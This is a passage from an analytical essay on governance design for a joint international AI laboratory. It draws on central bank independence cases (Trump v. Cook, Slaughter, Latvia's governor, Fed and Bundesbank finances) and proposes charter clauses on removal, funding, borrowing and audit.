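The Federal Reserve Act allows only *for-cause removal*, meaning a president needs a stated kind of reason to dismiss a governor. But the act doesn't define "cause", set out a procedure or name anyone to judge a dispute. Cook sued, and a district court ordered the Fed to let her keep working. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

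On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled against the government by five votes to four. The government had argued that only the president could judge whether there was cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct was enough, and that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office while her case went on. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected all three arguments, writing that accepting any of them would in effect let presidents fire governors at will.

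The majority decided the case on procedure. When Congress passed the act in 1913, courts already held that an official with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal. Cook was therefore entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, though the exchange could be entirely in writing. Trump's social media post met none of these requirements.

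The ruling gives less guidance on what counts as cause. Cook had argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility could count. The majority found this too strict and the government's definition too loose. In the majority's view, cause depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A court should ask whether the conduct makes the governor unfit or whether the president just wants someone more agreeable. The majority did not decide whether two false statements on mortgage forms would meet that test, or whether Cook had made them. Trump could try again to remove her after giving proper notice, and Cook could then go back to court.

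The four dissenters had different objections. Thomas would have held that the Constitution lets presidents fire governors at will. He also pointed out that other laws of the period expressly required a hearing and this one did not. Justice Samuel Alito, with Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the Court had decided difficult questions too early, on a record that did not even include the mortgage applications. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the Court had ruled the governors' protection constitutional when the government had not challenged it.

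Alito and Barrett had a point about haste, but Cook's narrow win should worry a drafter more. One more vote for the government would have removed her immediately. Congress had never written her right to a hearing into the act, so it rested on how judges had read fixed terms in 1901. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) observes that Congress could still list the causes for removal and prescribe a procedure.

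The court order that kept Cook in office has been the most valuable part of her protection so far. The committee that sets interest rates held ten scheduled meetings between the letter of dismissal and early December 2026. If a court could only have awarded her back pay at the end of the case, she would have missed all ten, and winning would not have undone the decisions made there.

### A hearing before the president's own advisers

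On 9 October 2026 Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the charges against Cook. President William Howard Taft had used a committee of that name to decide whether to fire two customs officials, and Roberts had described it in his opinion as more than the law required. Trump wrote in a memo that Cook "shall" attend a White House hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026).

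The committee has three members: Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom Trump appointed to lead the federal agency on job discrimination; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. They will give a recommendation on whether Trump has cause to fire Lisa Cook. Her lawyers called the committee biased and said she had official meetings in Europe on the day of the hearing. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reports that the two sides asked the district judge on 6 November to put the court case on hold.

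On 17 November Cook declined to attend. Her lawyer wrote that the committee looked like a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration had threatened to go ahead without her and warned that the committee might count her absence against her. The hearing is now set for 14 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026). Neither side had announced a further step by early December.

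The administration can fairly say it is offering more than the Supreme Court required. Cook now knows the charge, has had weeks to prepare and could answer in person. But the ruling did not require an impartial judge. All three members of the committee owe their positions to the president, who has already tried to fire her and will make the final decision. A court can review that decision, but under the ruling it must give him some deference. A charter that promises a hearing therefore protects a director only if it also names who holds the hearing.

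### Why the Fed is an exception

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on the same day as the Cook ruling. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without accusing her of anything, although the law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. As Mueller reported in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* (2026), the justices ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to fire such officials.

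Roberts wrote both opinions, as Bomboy noted in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026). In *Slaughter* he reasoned that an agency that enforces laws against private parties exercises executive power, so the president must be able to control it. The Fed also regulates and fines private banks, but Roberts exempted it because the First and Second Banks of the United States had been independent of the president too, and because monetary policy should be free of political interference. Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. Thomas added that those early banks did not regulate anyone, which seriously weakens the comparison.

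Slaughter lost her job and Cook kept hers, even though Slaughter's statute was more precise and listed the grounds for removal. Careful wording in a charter can't protect an official if the constitution doesn't allow that protection. An American agency that licensed AI companies would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*, and it would have no precedent like the First Bank of the United States to rely on. An international organisation has a better chance of protecting its directors, because they would not be officers of the United States. The US government could still dismiss its own delegates at will, so a director's seat should not depend on holding a national post.

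Roberts also warned that the ruling did not mean Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. A body that takes on unrelated tasks may therefore weaken the legal case for its independence.

### Criminal investigations

A government that can't dismiss an official may still be able to pressure them with an investigation. Early in 2026 the US Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, over brief testimony he had given about the renovation of its buildings. Powell said publicly that the threat of charges was really about interest rates. Rugaber reports in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) that a judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case. Powell kept his post, but an official who expects legal bills after every unpopular vote may start to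 vote differently.

In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe, and then barred him from doing his job. He was also a member of the ECB's governing council, so the ban interfered with a European institution as well as a Latvian one.

The ECB's statute lets a country remove its central bank governor only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Either the governor or the ECB's council can challenge the decision before the EU Court of Justice, and both did when Latvia suspended its governor, Rimšēvičs. Latvia argued that the rule did not apply because it had only suspended him during a criminal investigation. The court disagreed, because a country could otherwise get around the rule by calling every dismissal a suspension. In February 2019 it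 annulled the suspension because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct.

This is the closest precedent for a joint AI project. Latvia had to persuade judges from other member states, whereas Trump would first have to persuade his own advisers. The European procedure also annulled Latvia's measure directly, and Rimšēvičs went back to work, but only after a year out of office. During the case, the court had allowed him to name a substitute to fill his empty seat on the ECB's council, but it had not restored him to office.

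The ruling did not clear him of the charge. He served until his term ended in December 2019, and four years later a Latvian court convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. He appealed. If the conviction is right, the European court protected a corrupt official for ten months. The court still seems to have decided correctly on the evidence it had, because a government making a false accusation would have submitted much the same documents.

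### An appointment and removal clause

For a project with seven member states, such as the planned European laboratory, the clause might read:

1. The Project has a board of nine directors, each with one vote. The member governments together choose four, the members' national academies of science choose three, and a joint committee of the members' parliaments chooses two by a two-thirds majority. No more than two directors may come from one state.
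2. A director serves one term of six years and may not serve again. Three terms end every two years. During the term a director holds no other public post and takes no pay from a member government or a partner of the Project.
3. A director whose term has ended stays until a successor arrives, but for no more than six months. If the seat is then empty, the tribunal fills it by lot from a reserve list that all the nominators approved in advance.
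4. The tribunal may remove a director only for serious misconduct in office, including withholding information to which the members are entitled; for dishonesty or crime, before or during the term, that makes the director unfit for the work; for incapacity lasting six months; or for breaking the second paragraph. How a director votes is never a ground.
5. Three member governments or five directors may bring a charge, with their evidence. The director has 30 days to answer. The tribunal consists of one judge from the highest court of each member, except that the judge from the director's own state does not sit. It decides within 90 days of the charge, and removal needs four votes. The reserve list supplies the successor.
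6. The director keeps the seat and the vote until the tribunal decides, unless the tribunal finds an urgent danger and suspends the director for those 90 days. An arrest, a travel ban or the refusal of a visa does not end or suspend a term.
7. The board appoints a chief executive, who has no vote on the board. Five directors may dismiss the chief executive at any time.

Under the first paragraph, the governments can't choose a majority even if they all agree. But governments usually control their parliaments, so they could gain a majority through the parliamentary seats. The two-thirds rule makes this harder, since most governments would need opposition votes. The academies are a weaker safeguard than they look because many depend on public money.

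Because of these limits, the term can be just six years. If the governments chose the whole board, a coalition that lasted four years would fill two-thirds of the seats. Under these limits, it would fill at most four seats, however long it lasted. A shorter term also keeps directors' knowledge reasonably current, and the ban on a second term means no director has to please a nominator to stay on.

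The rule against holding a second public post is partly a response to Moses and Rickover, who used their multiple offices to resist their superiors. It also guards against capture. When Miran joined the Fed's board, he took unpaid leave from his White House job instead of resigning. Whatever his own views, he was voting on interest rates with a job to return to under a president who wanted them lower.

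The fourth paragraph allows conduct before a director's appointment to count, which settles a question that the Federal Reserve Act left to the courts. Excluding such conduct would protect someone who had hidden a past as a foreign agent. But a hostile government can then search a director's whole life for a mistake, so the words "unfit for the work" and the judges who apply them matter a great deal. The list includes withholding information because Hoover's superiors usually had the power to act but did not always have the facts.

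The reserve list gives governments less to gain from bringing a false charge. In the United States, a president who removes a Federal Reserve governor also nominates the replacement. Three governments that drove out an inconvenient director under this clause would instead get a successor chosen by lot.

The host state could ignore the tribunal and refuse to let a director into the building. Under paragraph six, the director could at least still vote from abroad. Latvia obeyed the EU court because it wanted to stay in good standing with a much larger union, and a new laboratory would have no such leverage over its host. Members would be in a stronger position if some of the computers and staff were in other states.

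### Protecting a bad director or exposing a good one

Protecting a leader from removal carries fairly little risk when that leader is one of nine directors. A bad director changes a majority decision only if the other eight split evenly. Eight directors voting at random would split evenly about 27 percent of the time, and real directors agree more often than random voters would. A bad director could still leak secrets or bully staff, which is why the tribunal can suspend a director urgently.

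A sole leader such as Hoover is far more dangerous than a single director, because nobody can outvote a sole leader. The charter should therefore protect the directors from dismissal but not the chief executive, who would control the staff, the computers and most of the information the board receives. This would leave the chief executive more exposed to political pressure, but a government that wanted to give the post to an ally would have to persuade five protected directors.

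Committees should in theory decide more slowly than single leaders, but this may be less true in practice. The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan had Princeton students set interest rates in a simulated economy, alone and in groups of five. The groups did better and took no longer to react. The students faced no political pressure, so the experiment is better evidence about the quality of group decisions than about independence.

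When a government removes a good director, the other eight learn that they could lose their jobs over an old mistake if they vote the wrong way. Roberts made this argument about the Fed, and it would apply more strongly to people deciding whether to halt an expensive training run. The evidence that this matters is limited, since Cukierman and colleagues found no significant effect of the legal rules on dismissal in rich countries. Directors may respond less to the wording of the law than to how governments treat their colleagues.

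Ninety days is a compromise between the risks of a slow ruling and those of a hasty one. The Cook dispute has lasted more than fifteen months, and Latvia's governor waited a year for a ruling. A laboratory could train and release a new model in that time. A much shorter limit would favour the accusers, who can prepare their case before they announce it. Anyone accused of something complicated, such as helping a foreign company to obtain the project's models, would need most of the 30 days just to read the evidence.

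## Controlling revenue, surpluses and borrowing

A government that can't dismiss a body's directors can still refuse to fund their work. Many charters prevent this by giving the body its own income. The Federal Reserve and Moses's Triborough both had their own income, but only Triborough escaped control.

Central banks and runaway public authorities differ in what happens to the money left after they pay their costs. If the overseers collect this surplus every year, profits don't make the body stronger, but if the body keeps it, its overseers have less influence over it after each good year. A body that can also pledge future surpluses to lenders can spend decades of income at once, and the lenders then have a reason to defend it against reform.

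| Body | Who gets the surplus | Can it pledge future income? | Who approves its spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triborough under Moses | The authority | Yes | Its own commissioners |
| Federal Reserve | The US Treasury, above a small reserve | No need, as it creates money | Its own board |
| Bundesbank | The federal government, above a small reserve | No need, as it creates money | Its own board |
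| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | The government | No need, as it creates money | The bank and the finance minister, for five years at a time |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The bureau keeps what it doesn't spend | No | Its director, up to a legal cap |

The Federal Reserve approves its own budget, just as Triborough did, so who approves spending is a less reliable way to tell designed independence from escaped control than one might expect.

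### How money moves through the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that its twelve reserve banks earned $84.8 billion in interest in the first half of 2026, nearly all of it on government bonds and mortgage securities. They paid out $65.4 billion in interest, mostly to commercial banks that keep deposits with them. They spent another $5.5 billion on operating expenses, including $2.2 billion for salaries and benefits and $1.8 billion for the board in Washington and the cost of currency. After minor items, their profit was $14.1 billion.

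Each reserve bank has its own budget, which a committee of the board in Washington reviews. The board's members make the final decision, so Congress has no vote.

The law then divides the profit. Commercial banks that belong to the system must buy shares in their reserve bank, and they receive a dividend of at most 6 percent, which came to $0.9 billion in those six months. The reserve banks may keep a shared reserve, called the surplus, up to a fixed limit, now $6.785 billion. The rest of the profit goes to the Treasury. The Federal Reserve's *Section 7. Division of Earnings* adds that if a reserve bank closes, any surplus left after it pays its debts and shareholders belongs to the United States. New York City has a similar claim on Triborough's property, but it can collect only when Triborough closes, which has never happened, while the Treasury can collect every week.

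Congress has taken money from the reserve several times. It took about $3.8 billion in fiscal year 2000 and forbade the banks to replace the money that year. In 2015 it capped the reserve at $10 billion to help pay for roads and other transport, and the Fed had to pay $19.3 billion that December, according to Dodd Frank Update. Later laws lowered the cap to its present level. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fed's Balance Sheet and Quantitative Tightening* describes the cuts as a way to offset the cost of unrelated legislation.

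These raids did the Fed little harm, because it can create money to pay its bills. An AI laboratory whose members emptied its reserve to pay for roads might be unable to pay its staff after one bad year.

### The deferred asset

The Fed paid the Treasury $109 billion in 2021 and $76 billion in 2022. It then lost $114.6 billion in 2023, $77.5 billion in 2024 and $19.6 billion in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Fed reports narrowing US$19.6 billion loss for operations in 2025* (2026).

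The Fed had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. From 2022 it raised short-term rates to fight inflation, so its costs jumped while its income stayed nearly fixed. In the first half of 2025, its Treasury securities earned 2.39 percent on average, but it paid 4.25 percent on money it borrowed overnight from investment funds and foreign central banks.

An ordinary agency with losses on this scale would have to ask Congress for money. The Fed created the money it needed and recorded the shortfall as a "deferred asset", the profit it must earn before it resumes payments to the Treasury. If a reserve bank loses $10 billion one year and earns $4 billion the next, it keeps the $4 billion, and its deferred asset falls to $6 billion.

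The deferred asset reached about $245.9 billion in late January 2026, according to FRED's *Liabilities and Capital* (2026), a data series from the St. Louis reserve bank. By 9 September it had fallen to $232.9 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's weekly balance sheet, *H.4.1* (2026). At that pace the Fed would take more than a decade to clear it, though lower short-term rates would shorten that. Each reserve bank keeps its own tally. A few are profitable again and paid the Treasury $5.2 billion in the first half of 2026, while the New York bank still had $134.9 billion to make up.

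A good argument for this arrangement is that raising interest rates caused the losses, and a central bank that had to ask Congress for money afterwards might have raised rates too little or too late. But taxpayers bore the cost through lost Treasury income, and no legislature voted on the bond purchases that led to the losses.

A laboratory has no comparable reason to carry losses forward on its own authority, and its charter should not let it. Because a laboratory can't create money, a large loss would normally force it to go back to its members, and this is one of the few times they are sure to get its attention.

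### The Bundesbank's profit rule and its auditors

The Bundesbank's statute also caps the reserve and assigns the rest of the profit to the government. When the euro was introduced, the Bundesbank had to put 20 percent of its profit, but no less than 500 million Deutsche Marks, into its statutory reserve each year until the reserve reached 5 billion. A small fixed sum went to a fund for old claims from the post-war currency reform, and the federal government received the remainder. The minimum is now €250 million a year and the cap is €2.5 billion. The bank may use the reserve only to cover losses.

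Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank makes a profit of €4 billion and already holds €2.2 billion in its reserve. Twenty percent of the profit would be €800 million, but the reserve has room for only €300 million, so the government gets €3.7 billion.

This cap is softer than the American one. Before it calculates its profit, the Bundesbank may set money aside for general risks, as far as "reasonable commercial judgement" warrants, which leaves less profit to share. It built up large provisions in this way, which let it hold far more than €2.5 billion, and used them to absorb its losses in 2023. In 2024 the provisions were gone, and the bank carried forward a loss of €19.2 billion, much as the Fed had done.

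If the government receives the bank's surplus, ministers have an interest in how the bank measures it. In May 1997 Germany was struggling to meet the euro's entry limits on public borrowing, and the finance minister, Theo Waigel, wanted the Bundesbank to revalue its gold and pay out the gain that year. The bank objected in public, and Waigel soon agreed to wait until 1998 for the money. Members of an AI project would face the same temptation whenever they needed cash, and the quickest way to increase a laboratory's profit might be to release a model before the testers had finished.

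The Bundesbank needs the agreement of the Federal Court of Auditors, the independent body that checks federal spending, to appoint the outside accountants who audit it. The court then bases its own audit on their report. In the 1990s the results went to the finance ministry. Under the statute as amended to 2013, the Bundesbank must also present its accounts and the accountants' reports to the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, and the court reports its findings there.

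The bank must also plan its costs and investments before each year starts, and afterwards compare the plan with what it spent. The finance ministry and the court receive both the plan and the comparison, while parliament receives only the comparison. None of them can veto the plan. They can complain about extravagance, but stopping it would require a change in the law.

### New Zealand: a governor leaves over the budget

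New Zealand gives its finance minister much more say. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Our 2025 funding agreement* sets out how much of its revenue the bank may keep for operating costs from 2025 to 2030, with the rest going to the government. The minister and the bank negotiate a new agreement every five years. In between, the bank knows what it can spend, but the minister has a lot of leverage when an agreement is about to expire.

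In early 2025 the governor, Adrian Orr, thought the finance minister, Nicola Willis, was offering the bank too little funding. In late February it became clear that the bank's board would accept considerably less than he thought necessary. Orr resigned on 5 March. investingLive (2025) puts the eventual funding cut at 25 percent and says Orr would have accepted 16.5 percent.

The public did not learn this at the time. The bank told reporters that Orr was leaving for personal reasons, according to RNZ's *Finance Minister Nicola Willis criticises RBNZ over handling of Adrian Orr's resignation* (2025). In June the bank released documents under the country's freedom of information law. RNZ's *Documents reveal why Adrian Orr suddenly quit as Reserve Bank Governor* (2025) describes an "impasse" over the money, and interest.co.nz reports that Orr had also raised concerns about the bank's independence.

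Tibshraeny (2025), in *'Lack of trust'*, reported that the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about official secrecy, had forced the bank to reveal more about Orr's resignation. Orr had stepped aside temporarily on 27 February, and the board had sent him a letter of concerns. He agreed to resign if the board withdrew the letter. The board's chair, Neil Quigley, resigned about six months after Orr.

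Willis was entitled to limit the bank's costs, and there is no sign that she wanted a particular interest rate in return. Orr's relations with his own board had also broken down, so calling this capture would be too simple. But a minister who did want lower interest rates could use the same negotiation to wear down a governor, and for three months outsiders could not have told the difference. Publishing the bank's request and the minister's offer when each was made would have helped them.

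### A bureau that draws its money from the Fed

The US Congress went further in 2010 when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve has to pay that amount out of its earnings, up to a yearly cap. The original cap was 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or about $734 million in 2022. The bureau can keep any money it doesn't spend.

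Trade associations for payday lenders, which the bureau regulates, challenged this arrangement in court. The US Constitution allows the government to spend public money only under "Appropriations made by Law". In 2022 a federal appeals court held that a standing right to draw money from the Fed did not qualify. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024, by seven votes to two, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America*.

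Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a stated source for stated purposes, and that it doesn't have to set an exact sum or expire after a year. Early Congresses had let the post office and the customs service fund themselves from the money they collected. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that no earlier agency had combined so many kinds of financial freedom. The bureau chose how much money to take, drew it from another body that Congress doesn't fund, and could keep what it didn't spend. He thought Congress had given up its main means of control.

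Later events partly answer Alito. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent by ordinary law, so it had not lost control of the bureau's money. The serious threat to the bureau's budget came from its own acting director, Russell Vought, who was also President Trump's budget chief. In February 2025 he told the Fed that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. The Fed's accounts show that it paid the bureau $245 million in the first quarter of 2025 and nothing in the second.

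That November the Justice Department argued that the Fed had no earnings to share with the bureau while its interest payments exceeded its income. The deferred asset, an accounting entry for the Fed's own losses, had become a reason to cut off another agency's funding. A federal judge rejected the argument in December. The bureau received $145 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $76 million in the second.

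Guaranteed funding therefore protected the bureau from Congress but not from a president who could choose its director. The budget for an AI laboratory's safety testers should not depend on the chief executive requesting it or on how anyone defines "earnings".

### What a pledged surplus is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A joint AI project earns 40 billion a year from selling access to its models. Its members have approved a budget of 25 billion, which leaves a surplus of 15 billion.

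If the project may pledge that surplus to lenders for 30 years at 5 percent interest, the most it can borrow is

15 × (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 231 billion

By borrowing against its surplus, the project could immediately raise more than nine years' worth of its approved budget and spend it on computing that the members never voted for. If the charter requires the project to return the surplus, it cannot pledge that money for a loan.

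The debt would also limit the members' successors. After ten years the project would still owe about 187 billion. New governments that wanted to close the project would have to raise that sum or keep earning revenue from the models for another twenty years.

The effect on safety decisions could be worse. Suppose the safety board halts a model that brings in 10 billion a year. Without debt, the project still earns 30 billion, spends its planned 25 billion and returns 5 billion to the members instead of 15 billion. With the debt, it must first pay the lenders 15 billion, which leaves 15 billion for a budget of 25 billion. The safety board would then have to choose between keeping a dangerous model in use and causing mass redundancies among its colleagues.

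The charter has to cap reserves as well as ban borrowing. A project that kept its surplus and invested it at 5 percent would have 231 billion of its own within about twelve years. It would reach the same position more slowly than by borrowing, but with no lenders to satisfy.

### Computing power and model access as money

An AI laboratory can get much of what it needs without handling cash. Suppose a chipmaker offers it processors worth 20 billion in return for ten years of early access to the laboratory's models. A rule about borrowing might not apply because no money changes hands, but the deal is a loan, since the laboratory receives something valuable now in exchange for future income. At 5 percent interest, it would repay the chipmaker with access worth about 2.6 billion a year.

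A laboratory can also win political support by granting access to its models, as Triborough did with fees and commissions. If it let helpful ministries try its best model six months before the others, it would soon have supporters in several governments without recording any expense in its accounts.

Spare computing time may be more dangerous than spare cash. If the members approve 100 million processor-hours and the laboratory needs only 70 million, it could use the remaining 30 million to train an unauthorised model. It would not need to buy anything, so a check on payments would not reveal the training.

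The obvious remedy is to record all of this as income, but it is hard to price. Unlike processor time, access to an unreleased model has no market price, and the laboratory knows better than anyone what that access is worth. One fairly simple rule is to use the price of the closest model that the laboratory sells to outsiders and let the auditors adjust it. The estimate will often be wrong, but recording even a poor one discloses the deal to the members.

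### A finance clause for a joint AI project

Clauses for the seven-member project might read:

1. Every three years the members approve, by a vote of three-quarters, a budget for each year in money and in hours of computing. Safety testing has its own budget, which the members may raise but not cut during the three years. The Project's request and each member's reply are public.
2. If the members do not agree on a new budget in time, the last one continues for a year and then falls by a tenth each year. The safety testing budget does not fall.
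3. Members pay their shares before each year begins and may attach no conditions. A member that is six months late loses its vote on the budget, and its access to new models, until it pays.
4. All income belongs to the members. The Project may keep a reserve of up to six months' budget, for losses or an orderly closure. Within 90 days of the audited accounts, it returns everything above that under the formula the members have agreed. If a loss exceeds the reserve, the members decide how to cover it.
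5. The Project shall not borrow, guarantee a debt, or promise future income, computing or access in return for money or goods now, unless the members approve the amount and terms by a vote of three-quarters. No such debt may last more than ten years, and the Project may repay it early without penalty.
6. No contract may limit the members' power to change this charter, halt a model or close the Project, or make them pay for doing so beyond the debt itself. The Project shall put this paragraph in every contract.
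7. Computing, chips, electricity and access to models count as income at their market price, or at the auditors' estimate where there is none. No member or partner may supply more than a third of the computing. Hours that the approved budget does not need go back to the members.
8. The Project appoints its auditors in agreement with the members' national audit offices, which may inspect any account or contract and report to the members' parliaments.

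New Zealand's agreements last five years, but the cost of training a model changes much faster than a central bank's wage bill, so three years seems safer. Any two of the seven members could block a budget, but they would gain little at first, because the second paragraph would keep a budget of 25 billion at that level for a year before reducing it to 22.5 billion and then 20.3 billion. The default budget would fall gradually because the laboratory could ignore a deadlock if it never fell, as the Port Authority could, and two governments could threaten to close the laboratory if it fell to zero.

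The third paragraph might not stop a rich member from using its contribution as leverage. The United States used to pay 22 percent of the budget of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. It stopped in 2011 because UNESCO had admitted Palestine and American law forbade payments to any UN agency that did so. Two years later the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's general conference, and it still did not pay. UNESCO kept Palestine as a member but had to cut its programmes and staff. Losing access to new models would probably hurt a government more than losing the UNESCO vote hurt the United States, unless that government also hosted the computers.

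In the example, six months' budget is 12.5 billion. That is proportionally slightly less than the Fed's reserve, which would cover about seven months of its operating costs. Even when the members approve a loan, the ten-year limit cuts the most the project could borrow against its surplus from 231 billion to about 116 billion.

Lenders would dislike the sixth paragraph and charge higher interest. That seems a fair price for the members' freedom to change their minds. The paragraph protects lenders' right to repayment but gives them no say over the charter. A project restricted to short loans might struggle to finance buildings and power stations, which last much longer than ten years. The members could build these themselves and lease them to the laboratory. They would then also own something the laboratory can't operate without.

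Returning the surplus to the members is probably the weakest part of the clause. Seven finance ministries would come to expect the money, and some would press the laboratory to sell more and halt less. One way to reduce this pressure is to pay each year's surplus into an account that the laboratory can't touch and release it to the members over five years. A halt that cost 10 billion would then reduce payments to the members by 2 billion a year for five years, which a minister could accept more easily than a sudden gap in one year's budget.

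## Reporting, audit and outside expertise

Audited accounts would show the members what the laboratory spent, but not what its models can do. The members would mostly depend on the people who built the models for that information, much as the Justice Department depended on the FBI's summaries of FBI files.

To be accountable, a body has to publish information, explain its decisions to people who can question them, and face consequences if the explanation is poor. The political scientist Mark Bovens built a widely used definition of accountability from much the same parts. A body that only publishes can overwhelm its overseers with documents, and one that explains itself but faces no consequences can give the same weak explanation every year. Overseers who can impose consequences but lack good information may punish an unlucky decision and miss a reckless one that happened to turn out well.

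### What central banks have to report

In 1978 Congress required the Federal Reserve to report on monetary policy twice a year. The Fed sends a written report each winter and summer, and its chair answers questions about it in the House and the Senate. At first the Fed also had to announce how fast it wanted money and credit to grow and explain any departure from those plans. That duty lapsed in 2000, but Congress kept the reports and hearings.

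The committee that sets interest rates publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and a full transcript after about five years. Both show how each member voted. No statute requires the committee to release the transcripts, so it could stop.

Congress has accepted a limit on what its own auditors may examine. A 1978 law let the Government Accountability Office audit the Fed's supervision of banks and its general operations, but not its deliberations, decisions or actions on monetary policy. In 2010 Congress ordered a one-off audit of the Fed's emergency loans during the financial crisis. The House voted in 2012 and 2014 to lift the limit, but the Senate did not agree.

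The main argument for limiting audits of monetary policy is that politicians who disliked a rise in interest rates could use an audit to punish the central bank. The limit also deprives Congress of fairly little information, because anyone can see the interest rate and the inflation that follows. But exempting an AI laboratory's decisions to train or release a model from audit would hide what its members most need to know.

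Britain's finance minister, the chancellor, sets the inflation target, currently 2 percent. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor of the Bank of England must write the chancellor an open letter explaining what went wrong, what the Bank is doing about it and how long the correction will take. The governor writes again after three months if inflation is still outside that range.

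The Bank sent its first letter in April 2007, about ten years after becoming independent, and had sent about forty by the end of 2025. Mervyn King wrote fourteen of them. Andrew Bailey wrote one every three months from September 2021 until early 2024, while inflation reached as high as 11.1 percent. Each chancellor wrote back, usually to express support. No governor lost the job over a letter, and no chancellor used the legal power to take control of interest rates in an emergency.

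An outside review was more useful than the letters. In 2023, after members of parliament had criticised the Bank's forecasts, its governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review the forecasting. He found that some important software was badly out of date and made twelve recommendations. One feature of the letters is still worth copying, because a figure from the national statistics office triggers each one and the governor can't decide whether to send it.

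The European Central Bank's president appears before a committee of the European Parliament about four times a year, and the bank publishes its answers to members' written questions. The Parliament can question the bank's leaders but can't dismiss them, cut the bank's budget or change its mandate. It also can't block appointments to the bank's executive board. In October 2012 it voted against Yves Mersch's appointment because the governments had not considered any women, and the governments appointed him the next month.

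The ECB also omits individual governors' votes from its published accounts, which makes it harder for a government to punish its national governor. A joint AI project would have the same reason to delay publishing individual votes.

### What publication does to a debate

Economists can test the effects of openness by comparing what members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the public would eventually read it. Members had known that staff taped their meetings to help write the minutes, but most thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 Alan Greenspan, then the chair, revealed that transcripts existed going back to 1976. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and to release future ones after five years.

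In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software that sorts words into topics to study the meetings that Greenspan chaired between 1987 and 2006. The whole committee learned of the transcripts at once, so the economists compared newer members with experienced ones, expecting newcomers to react more strongly because they have more of a reputation to build.

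Newer members became better prepared, covering more topics and using more figures when the committee discussed the economy. But when it turned to interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. To weigh these effects, the three economists measured how often colleagues took up the subjects that a member had raised. By that measure, newer members became more influential, which suggests that better preparation mattered more than conformity.

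Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, who had studied the same change, reported a less encouraging result. They found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. Neither study could directly measure whether interest rate decisions improved, and influence over the topics of a meeting does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

Conformity would probably do more harm on a laboratory's safety board than at a central bank, because one person's doubt may be the only warning. The board should still keep a full record, since members will prepare better if they know someone will read it. Waiting several years to publish the record and giving members the right to attach a written dissent should limit the pressure to agree.

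### Who else can measure

Central banks employ many of the best experts on inflation, but outsiders can also judge their results. In the United States, statistical agencies outside the Fed measure prices. Investors trade both ordinary government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and the gap between the two interest rates gives a rough public forecast of inflation. Academics also test the Fed's staff forecasts once the Fed releases them, and these tests can show when the Fed knew more than outsiders did. Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that the staff forecasts had been more accurate than commercial ones.

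Governments sometimes interfere with official statistics. From 2007, Argentina's government pressured the national statistics office, which began to report inflation of roughly 8 to 10 percent. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found a rate above 20 percent. The government fined private economists who published higher figures, but it could not stop people abroad from checking prices online. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the American agency that measures employment and consumer prices, hours after it had reported weak job growth.

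Nobody can look up what an unreleased AI model does. The table sets out what might replace each of the central bank's outside checks.

| Check on a central bank | Closest replacement for a secret AI project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Inspectors who run tests that the members chose in advance | Models may recognise a test, and tests wear out |
| Bond markets | Rival laboratories | They disappear if all frontier work moves into the project |
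| Universities and private forecasters | A second team with security clearance | It is small and may share the staff's assumptions |
| Shoppers who see prices | Users and the project's own staff | Users see only released models, and staff can lose their jobs |

Some physical quantities are almost as easy to check as prices. The European laboratory's planned computing time would keep about 11,400 processors busy. If each one draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site should use about 17 megawatts. If the power company's meter shows 25 megawatts, somebody is probably running more than 5,000 extra processors. The laboratory doesn't control the meter. The reading can't show what the extra processors are doing, but it gives inspectors a precise question to ask.

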